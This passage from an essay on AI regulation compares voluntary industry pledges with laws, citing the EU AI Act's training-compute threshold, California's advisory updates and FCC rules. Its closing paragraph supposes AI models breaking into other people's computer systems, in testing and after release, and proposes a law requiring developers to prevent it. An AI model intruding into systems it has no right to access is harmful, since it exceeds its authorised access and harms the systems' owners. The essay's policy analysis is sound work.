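Even a company that stayed might ignore the test results. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that outside tests also need common measurement standards, clear responsibilities and a duty to fix the problems they find (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). The planned body could supply the standards itself but would probably need a law or a gatekeeper to enforce the duty.

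### Don't laws go out of date too?

Albergotti argues that AI laws become outdated almost as soon as legislators pass them, and prefers rules that are quick to correct. The 2013 Massachusetts repair law gives this argument some support, because it was binding but probably had much the same telematics gap as the voluntary memorandum.

The EU's AI Act may already have a similar problem. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led work on the Code warned that hundreds of models could soon pass that threshold, although they had written the rules for about five to 15 companies. A fixed threshold could also miss dangerous models if developers learned to build them with less computing power.

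But legislators don't have to write every detail into a statute. The European Commission can change the threshold itself, and the experts recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for instance every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. California's arrangement is weaker because officials can only advise. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's main definitions, but the legislature still has to act on the advice. The state could let a recommendation take effect automatically unless legislators rejected it within, say, 90 days. That would be faster, but it would give officials more power and companies less certainty.

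Voluntary agreements don't always change faster than government rules. The FCC took less than 20 months to extend some carriers' promise to support texting 911 to other carriers and many apps, while the advertising industry did not revise its first privacy code for eight years. AI companies revise their policies much faster than legislatures amend laws, but they can weaken those policies just as quickly.

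A law can avoid both problems by requiring a result and leaving the method open. The FCC did this with its rule on locating emergency callers, which still applied after the carriers abandoned the database they had promised in their 2014 plan. A similar AI law could require developers to keep their models out of other people's computer systems, both in testing and after release, and let each company set out its methods in its own policy. Developers could then change their methods as the technology changed, but they couldn't drop the duty by rewriting the policy.
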